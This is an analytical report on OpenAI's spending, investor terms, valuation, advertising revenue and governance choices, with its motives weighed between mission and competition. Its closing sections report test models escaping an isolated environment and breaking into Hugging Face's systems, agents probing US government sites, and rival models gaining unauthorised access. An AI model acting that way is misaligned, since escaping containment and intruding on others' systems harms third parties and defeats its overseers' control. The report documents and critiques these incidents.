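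Between $9 billion and $10 billion of the research bill went to researchers' pay and other non-compute expenses. OpenAI told California's attorney general in 2025 that rivals were offering researchers high pay. Without rivals, OpenAI would still need researchers but could probably hire them for much less. That fits the combined explanation well. Because some of the pay is in shares, it adds more to OpenAI's loss than to the cash the company has to raise.

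### Paying users, free users and sales

If research took about $9 billion of the 2025 cloud bill, about $7 billion was left for inference. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* puts the cost of inference for August to December 2025 at about $4 billion, against revenue of $6 billion. So in those months OpenAI spent about two thirds of its revenue on running its models, before paying for staff, sales or research.

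None of these sources separates inference for paying users from inference for free users. A rough calculation shows that the split depends on how much more compute a paying user uses than a free one. In the third quarter of 2026, about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid. If each paying user used as much compute as a free user, free users would account for more than 90% of the total. Their share would be 68% if a paying user used five times as much, about half at eleven times, and 35% at twenty times. OpenAI also runs inference for businesses that pay to build its models into their own software, so the free share of all inference is lower than the share within ChatGPT.

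Paying users can cover their own costs, but somebody else has to pay for free users. Inference for paying users is an ordinary business expense, which favours the competitive explanation, although profits from those users could fund the mission. Free use is harder to assign to either explanation because it both spreads the benefits of AI and builds a market. Some free users later subscribe, and since OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, it has also had a commercial reason to keep those who never do.

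OpenAI's sales and marketing bill grew fivefold in 2025. Zitron suspects that some of it is really inference, which OpenAI moved there to make its products look more profitable. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI“57亿美元销售费用”，比可口可乐还多，可能把毛利率“做高”了* reports this theory and notes that the bill is larger than Coca-Cola's annual marketing budget. If the theory were right and the inference were for free users, OpenAI's accountants would be treating free use as a way to win customers.

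The payments to Microsoft count against it. Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's computing that year but received only $527 million of the sales and marketing bill. Another supplier is unlikely to have provided billions of dollars' worth of inference, because Microsoft's total charges were already slightly higher than Epoch AI's figure for all of OpenAI's cloud spending. That reasoning could be wrong if a large part of Microsoft's charges had nothing to do with computing. If not, most of the $5.7 billion probably went on actual selling, including salespeople's pay.

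The next table matches each kind of spending with the needs it could meet. The need to cover losses has no separate row because it overlaps with all the others.

| Spending in 2025 | Amount | Need | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | $9–11 billion | Building AGI; matching rivals | Fits both |
| Researchers' pay and other research costs | $9–10 billion | Building AGI; matching rivals | Combined |
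| Inference for paying users | Part of about $7 billion | Serving users | Competitive |
| Inference for free users | The rest of that $7 billion | Serving users | Fits both |
| Sales and marketing | $5.7 billion | Matching rivals | Competitive |
| Administration | $1.6 billion | All of these | Neither |

Sales and marketing made up about a sixth of OpenAI's costs, and it is the only large item with a known amount that clearly favours one explanation over the other. A mission-driven lab might advertise to fund its research, but spending rose from $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion in a year, as one would expect from a company defending its place in a crowded market.

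### Plans, options and contracts to 2030

OpenAI's future spending on compute is much larger than anything in its past accounts, and reporters often confuse what it plans to buy with what it has to buy. A plan is a forecast, which OpenAI can cut at any time. An option lets it buy capacity later but doesn't oblige it to. A binding contract obliges it to pay even if it no longer wants the chips, unless the terms let it cancel or delay.

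| Reported in 2026 | Amount | What it appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| February | About $600 billion by 2030 | A plan that OpenAI gave investors |
| July | $750 billion by 2030 | A budget |
| July presentation, reported in September | $856 billion from 2026 to 2030 | A plan that includes infrastructure |
| July | More than $665 billion | Commitments for chips and data centres |

In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) puts the increase from OpenAI's February figure to its July figure at about 43%. Stan cautions that some of the increase may come from a change of definition, because OpenAI described the February figure as compute and the July one as computing power and infrastructure. OpenAI was also using the February figure to reassure investors that its spending was under control, whereas it prepared the July presentation for a computing deal, where it helps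 to look like a very large customer.

Rochefort's *OpenAI flambe* (2026) gives the $750 billion figure and describes it as a revised budget, 25% above the earlier plan. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) calls the same amount "commitments", which suggests that OpenAI owes all of it. Rochefort's description is safer, since a budget that rose by a quarter in a few months can presumably fall again.

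The closest figure to a total for OpenAI's contracts is more than $665 billion, which Deutscher relayed from The Information. That is larger than the February plan. OpenAI may have signed more deals since February, or some of the commitments may run past 2030. Part of the total could also be options or agreements that OpenAI can cancel. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI hasn't published the contracts. Even if every dollar were binding and due by 2030, OpenAI could still drop about $190 billion of the $856 billion plan.

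Investors would have to provide far less than $856 billion. In the July presentation, OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May. Stan explains that planned spending can rise while cash burn falls because partners finance much of the construction. OpenAI owns almost none of its chips and rents most of them on long contracts. A cloud company borrows money to build a data centre and buy the chips, and OpenAI then pays over several years to use them. But the $278 billion may already be too low, since the latest forecast for 2026 is $20 billion above an earlier one.

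Customers would have to pay for most of the rest. OpenAI expects revenue of about $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate from the $105 billion the company forecasts for 2027, the total for 2026 to 2030 would be about $880 billion, slightly more than the whole compute plan. A plan this large makes sense only if OpenAI expects to sell an enormous amount of AI, so it depends on OpenAI's place in the market, whatever the company hopes to do with the research the plan also pays for.

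We could test the two explanations by asking what would happen if OpenAI lost its rivals or its mission, but the contracts complicate this test because in either case OpenAI would still owe its suppliers for whatever it had committed to buy. Only its reasons for signing the contracts can favour one explanation over the other.

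## What the terms and size of the investment say about the business model

OpenAI can forecast any revenue it likes, but investors lose money if they invest based on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. The conditions they set and the price they paid are therefore useful evidence of what kind of business OpenAI has to become.

### Why investors wanted the profit cap gone

OpenAI arranged two large funding rounds, of $6.6 billion and $40 billion, while it still limited investors' returns. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had declined because they couldn't get ordinary shares. Those who did invest made their money conditional on "near-term structure changes". The company had already said publicly that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity", as Hays (2024) reported in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit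 company*.

The October 2024 round valued OpenAI at $157 billion, so an investor with a limit on returns of 100 times would have reached it only at a valuation of nearly $16 trillion, ignoring the effect of new shares. A limit of ten times would have applied from about $1.6 trillion, not far above the $1.4 trillion OpenAI asked for two years later. Investors who objected to a limit of that size may have expected the company to become one of the most valuable in the world.

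Investors may also have wanted something simple that they could sell. In its letter, OpenAI complained that its structure didn't offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", which is a different problem from low returns. According to Hays, investors would also have received none of the financial benefits of AGI under the old arrangements, because of how OpenAI would have licensed it. They would therefore have had no claim on OpenAI's most valuable product if it had achieved its mission.

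OpenAI removed the limits, which counts against the pure mission explanation, because a lab that put its mission above everything else would have kept them and built more slowly. The combined explanation also requires that OpenAI would have lost its place at the frontier if it had kept the limits, and removing them doesn't settle whether that is true. OpenAI told the attorney general that it was, but at the time it was asking him to accept the change.

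OpenAI did not give up the nonprofit's control, although according to Hays it planned to in December 2024. It changed course the following May, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Investors then committed $122 billion to a company whose board a nonprofit can dismiss. Either they cared much more about getting ordinary shares than about who appoints the directors, or they didn't expect the nonprofit to use its power against them.

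### Amazon's conditions

Amazon's $50 billion was the largest part of the March 2026 round, but most of it was conditional. The Republic reported that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and $35 billion later. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), the $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The milestone appears to be AGI, judging by heise online's *Record Funding*.

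Without the $35 billion, the round comes to $87 billion, which would barely cover the $85 billion OpenAI expects to burn across 2026 and 2027, even if every other investor paid on time. The listing that would release the $35 billion has also moved further away. Dina reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June to go public and that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027. In September Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public". That month OpenAI began looking for another $30 billion, nearly as much as Amazon was holding back. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the missing money would help to explain why OpenAI needed another round six months after closing a record one.

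The conditions also add $35 billion to what OpenAI would gain by listing its shares. Reaching AGI, which would once have cut investors out, would now bring in more of their money. This aligns the mission more closely with the investors' interests, but it also gives OpenAI a financial reason to declare that it has reached AGI, unless the contract leaves that judgement to someone else.

### Investment that comes back as purchases

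Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion of the $122 billion, or 90%, and all three also supply OpenAI. In its March announcement, OpenAI wrote that it trains its models on Nvidia's chips and runs most of its inference on them. It listed Amazon as a supplier of cloud computing and chips, and SoftBank as a data-centre partner. Bowden (2026) reports in *OpenAI Pulls in $110B From Nvidia, Amazon and SoftBank at $730B Valuation* that Amazon's cloud business also became the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that want to use AI agents as workers. The cash came with large infrastructure commitments, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*.

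Suppose, for example, that a chip maker buys $30 billion of OpenAI's shares, and OpenAI spends the whole sum on chips that cost the chip maker $12 billion to produce. The chip maker gets its cash back, so it has in effect paid $12 billion for $30 billion of shares. OpenAI has chips priced at $30 billion but no cash left from the deal for salaries or another company's chips. But if the chip maker could have sold the same chips to someone else at full price, it has given up $30 billion, as it would in any other investment of that size.

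OpenAI does get the computing, but the headline figure overstates how much money it can spend freely and may overstate what the company is worth. If the chip maker pays $30 billion for shares worth $20 billion, it breaks even if the sales bring it an extra $10 billion in profit. If every investor in March had overpaid by the same proportion, the $852 billion valuation would correspond to a true value of $568 billion. Nobody outside these companies knows the right adjustment, but a supplier, unlike a pension fund, has a reason to accept a high price.

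Events in the autumn fit this account. In March, investors other than the three large suppliers put in about $12 billion. The current round, which relies more on financial investors, had brought in about $11 billion by early November. The comparison is rough, because the price was higher and SoftBank was in talks to join again, but it suggests that demand from financial investors was never close to $122 billion. OpenAI has also continued to combine investment with supply. While negotiating with investors from the United Arab Emirates, it was discussing a deal for more computing capacity there, according to Dina.

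Announced sums can also shrink. Nvidia had planned to invest $100 billion, but that plan was "on ice" by the time it committed $30 billion, O'Brien noted in *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion Investment from Amazon, Nvidia, and SoftBank*.

Whatever OpenAI's motive is, a cloud company and a chip maker profit when it buys computing, even if it never leads the market. This helps explain why they are among its largest shareholders. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it can do well whichever of the two wins.

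### What the price requires

An investor who buys shares at a given price needs the company to grow into it. The revenue this takes is

V × (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (k × m),

where V is the valuation, r is the yearly return the investor wants, n is the number of years, k is the company's market value as a multiple of its yearly profit, and m is profit as a share of revenue.

Take the March valuation of $852 billion and an investor who wants 15% a year for seven years. Over that time 15% a year multiplies the money by 2.66, so OpenAI would have to be worth about $2.27 trillion in 2033. If the market then values it at 25 times earnings, it needs a yearly profit of about $91 billion. At a profit margin of 25%, that takes about $363 billion of revenue. At the autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion, the same steps give about $133 billion of profit and $532 billion of revenue. (According to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding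 Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, whereas Dina reports that it doesn't. The difference changes these figures by less than 2%.)

The assumptions are only round numbers, so the table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Profit and revenue needed at $852 billion | Profit and revenue needed at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $91 billion; $363 billion | $133 billion; $532 billion |
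| Return of 10% a year | $66 billion; $266 billion | $97 billion; $390 billion |
| Return of 25% a year | $163 billion; $650 billion | $238 billion; $954 billion |
| Value of 15 times earnings | $151 billion; $604 billion | $222 billion; $887 billion |
| Profit margin of 35% | $91 billion; $259 billion | $133 billion; $380 billion |
| 3% more shares every year | $111 billion; $446 billion | $164 billion; $654 billion |

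The last row matters because OpenAI keeps issuing shares to investors and staff, which dilutes existing stakes. The company therefore has to be worth more in total for early investors to get the same return. A 3% annual increase in the number of shares is modest for a company that sold 14% of itself in one round.

All of these figures also hold only if success is certain. If investors think there is a 50% chance that the shares become worthless, revenue in the successful case has to be twice as large, or about $725 billion at the March price.

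OpenAI forecasts revenue on roughly the scale the price requires. It expects about $35 billion in 2026 and about $350 billion in 2030, which would nearly meet the March requirement three years early. To meet the autumn requirement by 2033, it would then have to increase revenue by 15% a year.

The same assumptions can be used in reverse to estimate what the forecast is worth. Revenue of $350 billion at a 25% margin would give $87.5 billion of profit, and a valuation of 25 times profit would be about $2.19 trillion. An investor who wanted a return of 15% a year from the end of 2026 would pay about $1.25 trillion, the price OpenAI is now asking. At the original $1.4 trillion, the return would have been about 12% a year even if everything went to plan, so it isn't surprising that some investors objected.

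The exact match is a coincidence, but it shows how little room the price leaves for disappointment. It also depends on OpenAI being very profitable by 2030, which is difficult to reconcile with the company's cash forecasts. OpenAI's July presentation forecast that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If it burns $85 billion of that in the first two years, it will burn more than $190 billion in the last three. An investor at this price is probably counting on profits after 2030, or on selling once the shares are listed to buyers who would face the same arithmetic.

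### The amount and the price

The $363 billion in required revenue is based on OpenAI's valuation, not on the $122 billion it raised. If OpenAI had sold a larger stake for the same money, both the valuation and the required revenue would have been lower.

The amount invested sets only a minimum for how large OpenAI's business must become. If the investors who put in $122 billion owned the entire company and wanted the same 15% a year, it would have to be worth about $325 billion after seven years. That would take annual profit of $13 billion on revenue of $52 billion. The revenue is more than OpenAI expects this year, but about 216 million people paying $20 a month would provide it. A large subscription business could therefore justify the amount, but the price the investors paid implies a business several times larger.

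The price also reflects what investors hope for, which may differ from what OpenAI thinks it needs. These hopes and needs are linked because OpenAI gives investors its forecasts and must try to meet them after selling the shares.

### Which businesses are big enough

The next table shows what it would take for each kind of business to bring in $363 billion a year by itself. The prices and commissions are assumptions.

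| Business | Assumed terms | What OpenAI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $20 a month | 1.5 billion subscribers |
| AI agents for companies | $10,000 a year for each agent | 36 million agents |
| Advertising | 1.1 billion people who see it | $330 a year from each of them |
| Commerce | 2% of each purchase | $18 trillion of purchases |
| Research licensing | 5% of licensees' sales | $7.3 trillion of sales |
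| Donations | – | About 2,600 times the cash its early donors gave in total, every year |

Donations are out of the question. Licensing would cost less to run than a chatbot, so OpenAI might get by on royalties of $91 billion. But other companies would still have to sell $1.8 trillion of products based on its research. A lab that published its work and licensed some of it could be very useful to humanity, but it couldn't pay these investors.

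Subscriptions alone aren't enough either. OpenAI would need more subscribers than ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, fewer than 100 million of whom pay now. At the price of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan that costs $8 a month in the United States, it would need 3.8 billion.

Agents that do work for companies are the most plausible route because employers compare their price with a salary. OpenAI was already moving in this direction by March, when business customers provided more than 40% of its revenue and it expected them to provide half by the end of the year. Codex, its coding agent, had over 2 million weekly users. But competition is also strongest here. Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, describes OpenAI as rushing to keep up with Anthropic, which has won business customers with its coding tools.

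In practice OpenAI would combine several businesses. For example, 300 million subscribers at $20 a month would bring in $72 billion a year. Advertising would add $60 billion if it earned $40 a year from each of 1.5 billion people, and a 2% commission on $1 trillion of purchases would add $20 billion. That leaves $211 billion, or 58% of the total, for companies to pay.

OpenAI plans to combine them in what it calls a superapp, a single application that brings together ChatGPT, Codex, web browsing and agents. It expects people who use ChatGPT at home to want it at work too, so it would spend less on finding business customers. In its March announcement, it called its consumer scale "the front door for enterprise usage". Under this plan, free users are valuable even if they never pay or look at an advertisement, because some of them choose software for their employers.

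### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's advertising has gone from nothing to a significant business in less than a year. OpenAI had been preparing ads for some time, but on 2 December 2025 it declared a "code red" and moved its resources to improving its main product, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. It announced the first ad test on 16 January 2026.

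In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI justified advertisements by its mission, saying they would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. They would appear below answers for adults on the free and Go plans, but not near topics such as health or politics. OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT.

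A few days later, Friar defended the decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She said OpenAI meant AGI to help everyone, not only the part of "humanity who can pay", and needed "a strong business model" to achieve this, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) gives a commercial reason as well, linking the decision to a wider effort to find new revenue before a possible stock market listing.

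On 4 February, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising, and four days later it made OpenAI's advertising plans the subject of its first Super Bowl campaign. OpenAI still started its test of ads in ChatGPT that month. In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said it would expand the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

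| Date in 2026 | Annualised advertising revenue | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | Over $100 million | United States |
| End of August | $1 billion | More than 40 countries |
| 21 October | – | 89 countries; over 100,000 advertisers to date |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | – |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | – |

The August figures come from Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026), and the October ones from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar gave the last two revenue figures in early December, and cautions that a shopping holiday may have inflated the $3 billion. Days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion run rate, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results,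 according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

When its advertising business reached $1 billion, OpenAI called it "one pillar" of a diversified business model in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Rijo notes that the company was then preparing for a listing and under pressure to justify its $852 billion valuation. John Battelle, who wrote a book about Google's rise, was amused by the announcement. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026), he concludes that OpenAI isn't repeating Google's story but clearly hopes to.

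Even $3 billion a year from advertising is less than 1% of the $363 billion that the March price requires, and comes to under $3 for each person who sees the advertisements.

The mission argument for advertising is reasonable up to a point. Keegan suggests in *Altman* that Altman's April statement of principles, which stresses putting AI in everyone's hands, may partly have been a defence of advertising. On this reading, rivals such as Anthropic offer little for free and keep their best tools for people who pay. Advertising probably doesn't cover the cost of free use yet. OpenAI was spending roughly $10 billion a year on inference in late 2025. If free users accounted for half of that, they cost about $5 billion a year, and that has presumably grown since.

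If advertising revenue passes the cost of serving free users, OpenAI's choices will be better evidence of its motives. A company that wanted only to pay for access could then show fewer advertisements or give free users better models. If OpenAI instead adds more advertisements to raise profits, paying for access can't be its only reason for advertising, though it could still say that the profits pay for research. OpenAI has already said that it will introduce more formats and "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT.

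### Other reasons to raise a large sum

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that OpenAI raises a lot because it expects to spend a lot. Companies also raise money for reasons that have little to do with their expected costs.

The terms of an investment can signal a company's confidence in its business. Economists hold that a signal is informative only if a weak company would find it too expensive to copy. Hayne Leland and David Pyle argued in 1977 that founders show confidence by keeping a large part of their own company, because doing so would be a costly mistake if the business were bad. In 1984 Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf pointed out that managers know more than investors do and are most eager to sell shares when the price is too high, so investors should treat a share sale as mildly bad news.

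A large round may still reassure others. A company building a data centre for OpenAI wants to know that OpenAI will be able to pay, and it may take comfort from investors having looked at the accounts and bought shares. But in the autumn OpenAI probably wanted the cash itself. If it had mainly wanted to look strong, it should have stopped when investors refused to pay $1.4 trillion. Instead it accepted a lower price, a smaller target and a later deadline, all of which made investors' doubts public.

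Another possible reason is to scare off competitors. The "deep pockets" theory, which Lester Telser set out in 1966, holds that a rich company can sell at a loss until a poorer one runs out of money. Suppose both lose $1 on every unit, and the rich company sells 100 units a month while the poorer one sells 20. If the poorer company has $120, it fails after six months. A company known to have enough money might not have to sell at a loss at all, because rivals would expect to lose and stay away.

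John McGee had already raised the main objection in a 1958 study of Standard Oil. In the example, the large company loses $600 to destroy a rival that loses $120, and it recovers the money only if it can later raise prices without attracting new competitors. Other critics added that lenders should be willing to keep the small company alive if its business is good. In 1990, Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein answered that lenders can't easily tell whether a price war or poor management is hurting a company. Lenders therefore protect themselves by cutting off companies that do badly, and a richer rival can take advantage of that.

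Some of OpenAI's behaviour fits the theory. It gives its product away to more than a billion people. It has also cut the prices of some cheaper models and told investors that it could cut them further, according to 金融界's *OpenAI加速融资300亿美元，力争抢在Anthropic IPO前锁定资金* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. But OpenAI has richer rivals. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of the profits of their other businesses, and another $20 billion for OpenAI won't deter them, though it might deter a start-up. In Bolton and Scharfstein's terms, OpenAI looks more like the company whose investors might lose patience, which gives it a reason to build up cash while it can.

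That makes the need for a buffer a more convincing explanation of the autumn round. Investors familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that it needs money to meet its infrastructure commitments and to protect itself if a weak market delays its 2027 listing. Their concern was reasonable because shares and bonds of the cloud company CoreWeave had fallen as investors reconsidered its nearly $50 billion of borrowing, and several data-centre companies, including OpenAI's partner SB Energy, had withdrawn or paused their own listings. OpenAI had little else to fall back on, since its unused credit line in March was about $4.7 billion, which would cover less than two months of this year's cash burn.

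OpenAI may be seeking more money than its plans require, as a buffer against unexpected costs and delays. A lab devoted to its mission would want this protection as much as a commercial one would, since bankruptcy would end the work of either.

The timing of the round is easier to connect with a competitor. Reuters reported that OpenAI was moving unusually fast because it wanted commitments before Anthropic's stock market listing, expected in mid-November. The two companies were courting many of the same investors, and OpenAI met some of them the week Anthropic held an investor day. By finishing first, OpenAI could secure money that might otherwise have gone to Anthropic and avoid a direct comparison once Anthropic published more of its accounts. Edward Best, a lawyer not involved in the deal, suggested that a company in this position might want to establish its own valuation first.

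In August Friar told employees not to worry if Anthropic went public first, because "we are running our own race". Two months later OpenAI was asking investors to sign within about a week. Tangermann reports that by early November it had less than half of the $30 billion it wanted. The funding had to arrive before the middle of November because OpenAI was competing for investors' money, not because of a technical discovery or competition for users or AGI.

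These reasons make it hard to infer a lab's expected costs from the size of a round. The valuation is better evidence of the kind of business the lab needs, because any lab that sells shares at a valuation of $852 billion has to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue or disappoint its investors. A research institute or a charity couldn't do that, so the most likely result is a company that sells AI to employers on a huge scale. The valuation isn't evidence of why the lab sold the shares, because a founder who wanted only to get rich would owe investors the same return as one who wanted only to build AGI safely, and both would soon be selling agents to businesses and advertisements to consumers.

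## What OpenAI did when mission and advantage pulled apart

OpenAI's motive is easier to see when it can't serve both its mission and its market position and has to give something up.

How much such a choice reveals depends on what a lab with the other motive would have done. Suppose someone considers the mission and competitive explanations equally likely, then learns that OpenAI delayed a product for safety reasons. If a mission-driven lab would do this 80% of the time and a purely competitive lab 10% of the time, the mission explanation becomes 89% likely. If the competitive lab would do it 60% of the time, perhaps because it feared lawsuits, the mission explanation becomes only 57% likely. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to every case below.

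### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors other than Altman and Brockman, including Sutskever, made the decision. The dismissal put in doubt an employee share sale that OpenAI was arranging.

Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Investors also pressed the board to take Altman back. Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

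OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and summarised its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not led to the dismissal. That May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had withheld information for years, had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, and had misinformed it about the company's safety processes.

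These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board can't protect the mission if its chief executive misleads it, so the board's loss of trust in him could be a mission problem even without a dispute over a particular model. Still, the dismissal probably wasn't a simple choice between safety and profit.

The directors faced that choice afterwards, when they had to decide whether to stand by a decision that might destroy the company. The New York Times reported that when executives warned of a collapse, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Nobody who wanted only to keep OpenAI ahead would have said that. The board had the legal power to put the mission first, but it gave way within five days because the people opposing it could take the research elsewhere.

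Even a board that cared only about the mission might have backed down. If nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building the same technology at a company that no charity controlled. The episode is therefore better evidence of who holds power at OpenAI than of what its directors wanted.

### The promise to step aside

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the stop-and-assist clause, its promise to stop competing with a careful project that comes close to AGI first. It may have come closest to using it in the days after the board dismissed Altman. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. He opposed the idea, and the merger did not happen.

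Since then OpenAI has lost its clear lead. It declared a "code red" in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, a strong new model, and in 2026 it was rushing to catch up with Anthropic's coding tools. Both times it responded to a rival's success by competing harder, as the competitive explanation predicts. The response to Google is weak evidence for that explanation, because OpenAI's founders never trusted Google with AGI, so the mission could also explain competing with it. The response to Anthropic is stronger evidence, since former OpenAI researchers founded that company and say they compete for the sake of safety.

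The argument that Anthropic meets the conditions starts with timing, because OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, notes that Altman recently said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, a rival at about the same level very likely has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Altman also supported the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive proposed, so he presumably doesn't regard Anthropic as reckless.

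OpenAI has several possible answers. Its promise covers a project that "comes close to building AGI before we do". This could mean that the rival gets close while OpenAI is still far away, which would rule out a tie, or that the rival gets close before anyone has built AGI, in which case a tie might be enough. OpenAI could also say that Anthropic doesn't share its values, because Anthropic offers less for free, or that Anthropic isn't careful enough. Not For Private Gain points out that Anthropic's models have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing.

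None of these answers is unreasonable, but OpenAI hasn't publicly given any of them. In September the coalition found that the company had given little public indication of how it regards the promise, and asked it to confirm the promise and describe any preparations for keeping it. Nobody can easily force OpenAI to keep the promise, because it would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

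In 2018 OpenAI promised that, under certain conditions, it would stop competing with a rival lab and help it instead. Those conditions may not yet hold, so OpenAI's failure to stop is weaker evidence against the mission explanation than its silence about how it would judge a rival and hand over its work. A lab that expected to keep the promise would want to settle both in advance. OpenAI's contracts for chips and data centres have also made the promise much more expensive to keep than it was in 2018, unless the company could cancel them or transfer them to the lab it was helping.

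### Two pauses in training

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. It announced both measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), writing that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

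The second pause covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) also reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days.

When the pause began affects how voluntary it looks. AP reported that OpenAI decided to stop only hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). By OpenAI's account, it had stopped five days before that disclosure. OpenAI is probably right, since it knows when its own training runs stopped, but it also benefits from the earlier date.

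OpenAI has described the cost of the pauses without giving a dollar figure, but we can estimate a rough upper limit for the idle chips. If research takes half of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI expects OpenAI to spend on compute this year, 25 days of research compute would cost about $1.7 billion. That is less than 4% of the cash OpenAI expects to burn this year, and the actual cost is lower because much of the research continued. OpenAI may also have used some of the chips to serve customers. Earlier in September, demand for the new Astra model was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

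Losing time may have hurt OpenAI more than leaving chips idle. Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so OpenAI was letting a direct rival gain on it. OpenAI also took on a continuing expense, a new monitoring system that uses extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors. OpenAI says it won't charge customers for this. If it monitored $10 billion of inference a year, the system would cost it $2 billion, more than the upper limit for both pauses.

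OpenAI said it paused because its safeguards had to stay ahead of its models' capabilities. It has also given reasons that would appeal to any business. Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called strong safeguards "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Customers are unlikely to buy an AI agent if they fear it will break into someone's computers.

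Critics point to OpenAI's conduct before the public knew anything was wrong. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of its tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The break-in at Hugging Face followed. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

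OpenAI continued its tests while the warning signs were internal and paused them once another company had suffered the consequences. We would expect this if OpenAI feared for its reputation. The innocent explanation is that its staff didn't understand what they were seeing, which the coalition accepts was true of the earliest signs. In that case, OpenAI would have had good reason to stop the tests once it learned how dangerous they were, whatever its motive.

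OpenAI also returned to work quickly. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), and by 11 September it had launched the model.

OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model reached that level, and the existing version didn't specify what safeguards such a model would need. Not For Private Gain objects that the company went ahead without the update and improvised its precautions. OpenAI says it did strengthen its safeguards and would revise the framework to match. The precautions may have been good, but OpenAI decided what was safe enough while preparing a valuable product for release, without a standard written beforehand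 to protect it from the temptation to be lenient.

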